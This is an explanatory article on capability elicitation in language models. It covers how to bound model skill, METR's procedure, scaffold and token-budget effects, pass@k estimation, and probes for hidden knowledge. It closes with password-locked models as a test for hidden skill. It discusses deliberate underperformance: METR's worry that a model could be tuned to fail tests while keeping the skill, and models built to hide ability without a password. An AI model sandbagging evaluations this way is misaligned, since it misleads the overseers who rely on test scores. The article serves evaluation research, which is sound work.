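# Capability elicitation and limits research in language models

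## What it means to bound a model's skill

Capability elicitation is the effort to get the best performance an artificial intelligence system can give on a task. Limits research studies where that performance breaks down. The system is usually a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers test language models mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies, regulators and scientists treat the scores as evidence of what a model can and cannot do, although it is much harder to show that a model cannot do something.

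In a hypothetical test, a tester asks a model to multiply 100 pairs of four-digit numbers. The model gets 12 right when told to reply with the number only, and 91 right when told to write out the partial products first. Only the prompt changed between the two runs, not the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds).

The model scored 91 when the prompt asked for the working, so it can do about nine in ten such multiplications under that condition. The earlier score of 12 shows only that one particular prompt fails to bring out the skill. A tester who stopped there and reported that the model cannot multiply would have been wrong, and might have seen no sign of the mistake in the first hundred answers. The model might get all hundred right with a calculator, so someone also has to decide whether to count calculator use as part of its skill.

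### A definition of capability

That decision belongs in the definition. Let T be the distribution of tasks, E the set of elicitation methods the tester allows, and B the budget. For each method e in E, let s(e, T) be the success rate: the probability that the model, used in that way, succeeds on a task drawn from T. Capability is then the best rate that any allowed and affordable method reaches:

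C(T, E, B) = max { s(e, T) : e in E, cost of e ≤ B }

The set E can include prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. B limits the tokens, attempts, training examples or money a method may use.

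A lower bound needs only one member of E. If the partial-products prompt reaches 91%, the maximum is at least 91%, however badly the other prompts do. But 91 out of 100 is a sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. A tester who tries fifty prompts and reports the best score has also selected partly for luck, and should run that prompt again on fresh questions.

An upper bound on C, unlike a lower bound, is a claim about every method in E. If a tester says C is at most 30%, they are claiming that no method in E would score higher within the budget, including the methods nobody has tried. The failed prompt rules out only one method from a list that may be endless, and researchers dispute whether anyone can complete such an argument for a capable model. A tester can always make the claim true by shrinking E. If E contains only the number-only prompt, C is about 12% and the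 bound holds, but few people would find it useful.

Both bounds hold only for a stated task T, set of elicitation methods E, budget B and success criterion. When E or B grows, the model's measured capability C can rise or stay the same but never fall, so a lower bound still holds after a new prompting method is added, but an upper bound may not. When E or B shrinks, upper bounds still hold but lower bounds may not. For example, if answers are capped at twenty tokens, the partial products no longer fit and the 91% lower bound is no longer supported. Changing T can move C in either direction, so a score on four-digit numbers doesn't establish a bound for eight-digit numbers. C also depends on the success criterion, since getting within 1% of the true product is easier than getting the exact product, and getting five correct attempts out of five is harder than getting one.

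The definition also gives a meaning to the elicitation gap, the difference between measured performance and the performance reachable with more elicitation. Judging by the second prompt, the gap for the number-only prompt is about 79 points, but it may be larger because nobody has measured C itself.

### Three questions inside "what can it do?"

People who ask what a model can do may want to know whether it can ever succeed, whether it succeeds reliably, or whether anyone can rule success out. Each question requires different evidence.

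A best-case result is the highest performance found under favourable conditions, and it is used to assess whether a model can ever succeed. Researchers often express it as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A reliability limit is the point in difficulty or variation beyond which a given configuration no longer succeeds at a stated rate. The configuration is everything besides the weights that affects a result, including the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning setting, budget and number of attempts. One such limit is a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. Ruling out success requires an upper bound, which neither a best-case result nor a reliability limit provides.

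A single average can hide which of these has changed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. At first it solves nine tasks every time and the tenth never, so the average, the share of tasks solved every time (the floor) and the share solved at least once (the ceiling) are all 90%. A harder environment could then lower the average to 60%, or 24 successes in 40 attempts, in either of two ways. The model may fail three of the nine tasks every time and still solve the other six every time, so the floor and ceiling both fall to 60%. Or it may solve each of the nine on some attempts but not on all four, so the ceiling stays at 90% but the floor drops to zero, and the user has no task they can depend on the model to solve.

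The ceiling in that example is only a best-case result. Four failures on the tenth task are weak evidence about a fifth attempt. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, shows that if a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still reaches about 3/128, or 2.3%. The paper treats rates below that as practically zero. It calls tasks "feasible" when the model's success rate exceeds zero by a chosen margin, so that lucky guesses don't count as skill.

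That cut-off may suit a study of training, but it would be a poor safety guarantee. The interval includes a true success rate of 2%, and at that rate someone who can run and check a hundred independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts under one configuration also leave the rest of E untested, because they narrow the estimate of s(e, T) only for that method.

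### Two opposite uses of "upper bound"

The field uses the phrase "upper bound" in two opposite senses. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, April 2026) uses it to mean best-case performance, which is what an agent can accomplish with enough resources and with help past incidental obstacles, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep software out. The paper proposes eliciting these "upper bounds" with long real-world tasks in which humans help when an agent gets stuck. Stopping at a CAPTCHA is a spurious failure, meaning one that comes from something other than a lack of skill, such as a bug, a refusal, a formatting slip or a tight limit.

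They have good reason to look at the best case, because an average over many cheap runs can miss something that works only at high cost today but may soon be widespread. But a success of this kind gives only a lower bound on C, since a larger budget or a better scaffold might take the agent further.

In safety arguments, bounding a model's skill means establishing a level that the model does not exceed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI built harder evaluations to demonstrate that their models had not reached dangerous thresholds. For a time, people could cite particular scores as a cap on what the models could do. By early 2026, according to the essay, even the time-horizon tasks of METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, were approaching saturation, where models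 score so high that a test no longer shows the limit of their skill. A score can serve as an upper bound only if it is low and the testers elicited the model's skill well, and the score alone cannot confirm that they did.

A "best-case result" is the highest performance found, which shows that the model can do at least that well. A reader who mistakes it for a cap will wrongly believe that the worst is known. The term "upper bound" is best kept for a level that, according to some argument, the model does not exceed under any method in a stated set.

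### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists faced the same difficulty earlier when studying people and animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge. The failure alone does not reveal which kind it is. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply the distinction to machines.

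Firestone gives two examples from psychology of what happens when experimenters change the method. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected that the babies had poor control of their hands, so they showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, suggesting that they expected unsupported objects to fall. Changing the method did not reveal a similar hidden competence in the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unable to form English sounds, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone says that "we might feel safer" in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The hedge is apt because only one more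 method in E had failed, though it was well chosen.

Machines also have performance constraints. In image recognition, Firestone's field, a program may have to choose from a fixed list of labels while a person can describe a picture freely, so different answers don't necessarily mean that they understand the image differently.

A language model's competence is harder to define, since it isn't obvious what it means for a model to "know" something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) treat the model as the function that turns a list of tokens into scores for the next one, and the prompt, sampling procedure and scaffold as background conditions. They attribute to most practitioners the view that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least one set of background conditions. This is close to the definition of C, but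 with "reliably" in place of a success rate and no explicit budget.

Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed reliably by coincidence. A model that receives the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" gives the right sum without doing the addition. They cite two findings of similar problems in serious evaluations. One is that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely through shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. The other is that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects.

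On one account, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at the task. For addition, an evaluator can check this by altering the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The evaluator does not count outputs that fail this check.

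The condition removes memorised answers from the evidence for a lower bound, and refusals and misread instructions from the evidence for an upper bound. A generous evaluator could use it to excuse every failure as a lack of trying, so Harding and Sharadin ask for a test chosen in advance. They concede that the verdict gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs, and that behaviour alone may not show what explains an output. In some cases the condition also seems irrelevant, because a model that reproduces working malware from memory still gives the user working malware.

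For most purposes, two restrictions on C have much the same effect. T should contain tasks the model has not seen, and E should exclude methods that supply the answer. A difference remains over fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so a fine-tuned model is strictly a different one. Keeping fine-tuning in E makes sense when the question is what someone with the weights could get out of them.

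### Prompts against probabilities

An early demonstration that a test method can hide a model's skill came from grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways to test what a model has learned about language. Given the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. The prompting method puts the fragment inside a question about which word is likely to come next, so the model has to process a question about language as well as the fragment itself.

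Hu and Levy tested six models, all now outdated: three from the Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, to pick the more plausible of two words (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The direct method nearly always did best. One exception was a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, where its accuracy in comparing sentences was 0.6 and that of the prompts was 0.8. Prompts that showed both sentences of a pair did better than prompts about one sentence at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failure under such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule being tested.

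Hu and Levy suggested that if language models have competence at all, it lies in the probabilities they assign, while their answers to prompts are performance. They discuss an argument by the linguist Roni Katzir, who had rejected this distinction for models. He held that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, and that extra time, which can help a human reader understand a long sentence, does not help a model. Hu and Levy replied that a model's errors can be corrected by putting worked examples in the prompt or letting it write out its reasoning before answering. The invented multiplication case follows the same pattern and is hard to reconcile with Katzir's view.

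Later results cast doubt on the view that probabilities measure a model's skill accurately and prompts measure it poorly. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models of the previous generation on grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when measured by direct probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more scored higher when prompted. The two methods also agreed poorly on individual items, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.25.

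*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) repeats the comparison between prompts and probabilities with seventeen current models of up to 35 billion parameters, using 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in stress. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits as a reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Probabilities did better than chance in every model and better than prompts in the smaller models. In the larger Gemma 4 models, however, a prompt that set the two sentences side by side did much better than probabilities.

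Pasternak suspects that models seldom write a word in capitals or bold unasked, which makes the probabilities they assign to such sentences less reliable but matters less when the sentences are in the prompt. Replacing the usual markers with random strings of symbols supported this, because accuracy fell under both methods but fell proportionally more when measured from probabilities. Testing with prompts alone would therefore underrate the small models, while testing with probabilities alone would underrate the large Gemma models.

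## Raising performance with prompts, tools and more computation

Testers have only a few methods to choose from when they test a model's grammar, but many more when they test an agent that browses the web or writes software. The agent's score depends on the prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget together, and nobody can try every combination. Testers therefore need a way to decide where to look for a better score, when to stop looking, and what to do about the failures that remain.

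### METR's procedure

In March 2024 METR published elicitation guidelines that aim for a score representing what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to carry out all of that improvement. METR gives three reasons for not simply testing a model as it is. Someone who steals or downloads the weights can improve the model. Even if the weights are secure, users will try prompts and tools the evaluator never thought of. And a developer could tune a model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping the underlying skills, which is harder to hide if the evaluator actively tries to raise the score.

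The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal, then putting it in the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the scaffold lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and see its output, and handle tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). If the model is noticeably worse at these basics than older models, something in the set-up is probably wrong. If several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds exist, the evaluator should use the one that scores highest.

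Next, the evaluator runs the model on a development set, which is a set of practice tasks separate from the test, and reads the failures. METR sorts them by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Examples | On the development set | At test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to skill, with a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it stops to wait for an approval that nobody will give | Fix or work around every one | Repair it, or count the run as a success |
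| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Make a good-faith attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its summary of its own work leaves out something important | Improve the model or scaffold, or decide to repair such failures everywhere | Repair it only if the evaluator chose that option earlier |

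The evaluator repeats this until no spurious failures remain on the development set. The evaluator must also have either dealt with every major type of failure, or fixed the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep replacing them. The model takes the test only after both conditions are met.

METR classes a model's bad habit as spurious, rather than real, if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always assumes its tasks are easier than they are has a spurious problem, while one that guesses too easy on some tasks and too hard on others has a real one. Similarly, not knowing today's date is a spurious problem because one line in every prompt can supply it, but a hint that helps with only one task would give away part of that task.

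At test time, the evaluator can correct a spurious failure in three ways: fix the cause and run the task again, patch the problem and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The last takes little effort, but it assumes the model would otherwise have succeeded, and a model that refused a task might also have failed it. A score that includes such runs is therefore an estimate of C and no longer a strict lower bound. Reporting the score before and after these corrections would show readers how much it depends on predictions.

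METR also lists warning signs. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may earn high marks. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests that the evaluator has overfitted the set-up to the practice tasks. Excluding or repeating runs should never lower the total, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. Successes can also be spurious, because of a scoring bug or a memorised solution. METR asks for specific evidence before anyone discards a success, since a developer who wants a low score has a motive to dismiss successes.

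At the end, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough to cover what later elicitation might achieve. A third party can check the transcripts, but a stronger check is to have a second team try to beat the score. METR concedes that if another team tried a hundred strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, and it doesn't ask evaluators to rule that out. The declaration therefore covers only the methods the evaluators know about, which is less than an upper bound over E requires.

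When METR published the scheme, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It also had not tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups or whether they respond to repair as expected. It described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How far a scaffold can move a score

A well-known early example involves GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now long outdated. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and its developers concluded that language models still needed to improve. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on tasks that involve exploiting a buffer overflow, a common kind of memory error. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the format was unrealistically hard because the model had to answer without any written reasoning. They put the same model in Naptime, a scaffold that gave it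 tools and let it work in several steps. It scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

Repeating the original prompt twenty times raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20. Every success in those attempts earned only partial credit, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 however often they repeated the prompt. A tester who varied only the number of attempts would have found what looked convincingly like a ceiling, at half the score the model reached in Naptime.

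The Naptime scaffold did little for weaker models at first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in twenty attempts with it, against 0.19 with the old prompt. But Glazunov and Brand had reused the original test's instructions and so had not told the models that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When they added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72, and they expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

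Some of the improvement on a second group of tasks, on memory corruption, was spurious. They found an unintended shortcut, and removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts from 0.76 to 0.55. In 2024, they also thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter to working security researchers. By 2026, however, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

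Naptime changed the tools, the number of steps and the room for reasoning at once. Starace (2026) tried to vary only the scaffold in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He ran five recent models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the second, the model took the roles of planner, actor and reviewer. In the third, it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

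Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, scoring 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. These figures leave out runs spoiled by a fault in the provider's software. Counting those runs as wrong shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was 6 points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less to stronger models. Anthropic's three models fitted this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest, again without the spoiled runs. But on the harder questions, their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

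The 28-point figure is uncertain because the scaffolds did not all have the same tools. The ReAct version had a web browser instead of the search tool in the other two, and it lacked their text editor. Opus did about equally well in the two scaffolds with identical tools, so the tools could explain much of its gap. Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning off, though most people would turn it on for hard questions.

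Gemini 3.1 Pro gives cleaner evidence, because all its runs finished and two of its scaffolds had the same tools. On the harder questions, it scored 86% when it planned first and 75% in the three-role scaffold. But Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier questions when it planned first, and did clearly better in the other two scaffolds. No single scaffold in E was best for every model, so a tester who compares two models in one scaffold may partly be measuring which model suits that scaffold.

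The gap was larger still for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the provider adapter harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In the standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

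ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six reasoning settings. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, so picking the best of the six results barely overstates its performance there. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. Someone with only the standard harness could have raised the reasoning setting to the maximum, seen a score of 62.7%, and concluded that Astra was near its limit.

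METR's 2024 guidelines cited the difficulty of fitting everything important about a long task into the context window as an example of a real failure. A feature of the provider's own interface largely removed a problem of this kind for Astra on these games. Whether a failure is "real" in METR's sense therefore depends on which fixes are known at the time.

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. Astra's 99.9% counts as a lower bound on what it can do unless E excludes the adapter. However, comparing scores from different harnesses causes problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

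GPT-5.6 Sol does far better in other scaffolds. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran it in an agent built on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and it scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-3 at the highest reasoning setting. That score isn't directly comparable with ARC Prize's figures, because Rodionov used the 25 public games and ARC Prize uses a set it keeps mostly private.

Rodionov's main experiment changed a single instruction. Instead of telling the model to keep working until it had completed the task, the new instruction told it to stop and report back whenever it was unsure how to proceed. Nobody answered these reports, but a script reminded the model of its goal and told it to continue. Rodionov tested two models at two reasoning settings each, and the mean score on ARC-AGI-3 rose in all four cases, by 1.4 to 7.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks,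 scores changed only slightly, some up and some down. Token spending on ARC-AGI-3 also rose by 2% to 52%, so the new instruction may have helped partly because the models did more thinking.

### What a larger token budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of the budget more directly. In their main experiment, they ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. They added existing data from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Every model made five separate attempts at each task under each condition. The budgets were roughly 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' defaults.

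All runs in the main experiment used one simple ReAct scaffold. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the older part. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a separate language model ended the run after three consecutive answers that meant the same thing. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped after the first correct one. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The cybersecurity data came from a very similar set-up that always included feedback on correctness.

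The gains in this table are averages over models and both feedback conditions. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The "per tenfold increase" column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold steps between the usual budget and the tested one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Per tenfold increase | Still improving at the tested limit |
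|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | One of six without feedback, two of six with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
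| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |
| Capture-the-flag (71 hacking exercises) | – | 50 million | – | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones (one 32-step network attack) | – | 100 million | – | – | Three of five |

TerminalBench scores rose only slightly with extra tokens, as on the benchmarks where they barely help, but the usual limit is already 7.3 million tokens and the experiment extended it by less than half. Relative to the size of that extension, scores rose almost as fast as on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because it comes from a short stretch of the curve, but it is consistent with the finding that all six models were still improving at the limit.

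Models varied widely around these averages, with a spread of ±11.0 points on FrontierMath and ±10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, some of which may have appeared in the newer models' training data. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it didn't.

Newer models usually gained more from the large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, to exclude lucky successes. Later models reached more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four of the six. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the newest models' abilities the most, and make progress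 between generations look slower than it was.

### Reading a curve of success against tokens

A score at one token budget is a single point on a curve of success rate against budget. To draw the curve, a tester records how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded, then plots the share of runs that succeeded within each budget. The curve never falls, because a run that succeeds within one budget also counts as a success at every larger budget.

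If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, its last point is a lower bound and nothing more. To decide whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the last doubling of the budget. If y(t) is the success rate after t tokens, the slope at the limit is

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀(2)

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They describe the remaining growth as weak if g is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, a curve counts as rising if the last doubling added 0.3 points or more.

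That bar is low enough for two late successes to clear it on TerminalBench. The benchmark had 86 tasks with five runs each, or 430 runs per model and condition, so each extra success adds 0.23 points. FrontierMath had only 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points and can determine whether a curve counts as rising or flat.

Flat curves are harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, two models levelled off within the budget. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, stopped improving at a low level, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. A different scaffold might still have taken either model further.

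The test protocol can also flatten a curve, through time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor handling of long conversations. In this study, a likely cause is the rule that ended a run after three equivalent answers. When models received no feedback, this rule ended every run on HealthBench, 98% on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath. Stopping these runs ruled out any later success and left most of the large token budget unused. The extra tokens may have achieved nothing anyway, since a model that keeps repeating an answer might not find a better one, but we can't confirm that from the flat curve.

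HealthBench is the clearest example of how much the protocol matters. Its curves flattened for all six models within the usual 16,000 tokens, but the average rose from 50% to 78% when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. They describe weak growth as a property of their protocol and call their results a conservative lower bound on what simple methods of adding computation can achieve.

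### Counting the best of several attempts

The HealthBench figures are values of pass@k, which testers estimate from repeated runs. Suppose a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The tester can then ask how often a random selection of k of those runs would contain no success at all. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n (a different C from the one for capability), the estimate is

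pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten runs and one success, n = 10 and c = 1. For a single attempt, the estimate is 1 − 9/10, or 10%. For five attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 126 of them leave out the successful one, so pass@5 is 50%. Choosing half of the runs gives an even chance of including the one that worked.

A simpler calculation treats the observed 10% as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. On average this estimate is too low, so testers prefer the formula with combinations. But that formula needs many more runs than attempts. At k = 10 it gives 100% in this example, because choosing all ten runs always includes the successful one. If the true rate were 10%, ten new attempts would include a success only about 65% of the time. If no runs succeed, the formula gives zero for every k, however few the runs.

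The same measure can help a tester decide between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues held the total budget fixed at each benchmark's limit and compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only about 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and less than 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On these three benchmarks, a model works with tools over many steps and needs a long run to make progress. The split budget caught up with the single run at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. The newest models gained least from restarts, and three of the six did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

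A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the k. A programmer with a good set of tests can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that passes. A computer can check a formal proof, and a hacker knows when an attack has worked. But a patient who receives ten pieces of medical advice, of which one is right, may be no better off than with one piece chosen at random. The relevant measure in safety testing therefore depends on what the person in the scenario can check. For an attacker with an automatic check, it is pass@k at a large k.

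The UK study gives some idea of how much recognition helps. Submitting more than once in a run raised success on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the increase was 25 points with feedback from the software on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without it. Even without feedback, the main results counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or only the last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench. Rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

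### Answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem for simple facts, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain product. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models of an earlier generation, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and drew 1,000 answers to each question. At least one answer was right for 44.3% of the questions, though some of these were probably lucky guesses. The best method they tried for choosing among the 1,000 answers picked a right one for only 23.7% of the questions, about half as many. A single answer, built from the most probable token at each step, was right for 21.2%.

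That best method was a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a proposed answer is right from the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to look for knowledge that never reached the output. When none of the model's 1,000 answers matched the known correct one, they added the correct answer and used the probe to rank the full list. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when they also required that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

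In a similar case they describe, the question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe nevertheless ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

A probe needs training, so it might have learned the facts itself instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, books and companies in the training questions out of the test questions. A poor probe could also sometimes rank the right answer first by luck when a question has only a few wrong candidates. The amount of hidden knowledge varied widely between models. The probe's advantage over the best method based on output probabilities, measured by how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong one, was 57% for Gemma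 and 14% for Llama. It was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B in a smaller trial with 200 answers per question. The researchers leave open whether scale alone would close the gap.

These hidden answers do not yet count towards C on a task that asks the model to produce the fact, because the experimenters supplied the right answer and E should exclude that kind of help. The hidden answers would count on a task that asks the model to choose from a list, if E allows a probe. In either case, the 44.3% is not an upper bound on what the models know. Drawing more samples in the same way would probably add little. In one set of questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 answers covered only another 0.3% of the total probability. Reaching the remaining answers would take a different way of generating them, or perhaps a change to the weights.

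## Fine-tuning as a test for hidden skill

To test whether a model has a skill that prompting doesn't bring out, an evaluator can fine-tune it on very few examples and measure how quickly its score rises. Ten solved programming problems, for example, contain hardly any of what a person must learn to program. If a model fails nearly every problem before training on those ten and solves most new problems afterwards, it probably already had the skill, and the examples only got the model to use it.

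An unchanged score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed to bring out a skill the model has. To find out how often that happens, researchers need a model in which they have hidden a skill themselves.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built password-locked models by training them to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The finished models programmed well only with the password. The experimenters then tried to recover the skill without it. Because they knew the password produced a high score, they could measure how close other methods came.

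The models are long outdated, but the experiment is still the reference point for this kind of test. The table gives the results of fine-tuning on good demonstrations, mostly GPT-4's answers or reference solutions.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Result without the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Close to the score with the password; a single demonstration often recovers most of it |
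| Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia-1B | The same |
| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | Rises after very few demonstrations, then levels off well below the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B | Close to the score with the password, after a few hundred examples |

A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which may be why each example did less there than a whole program did.

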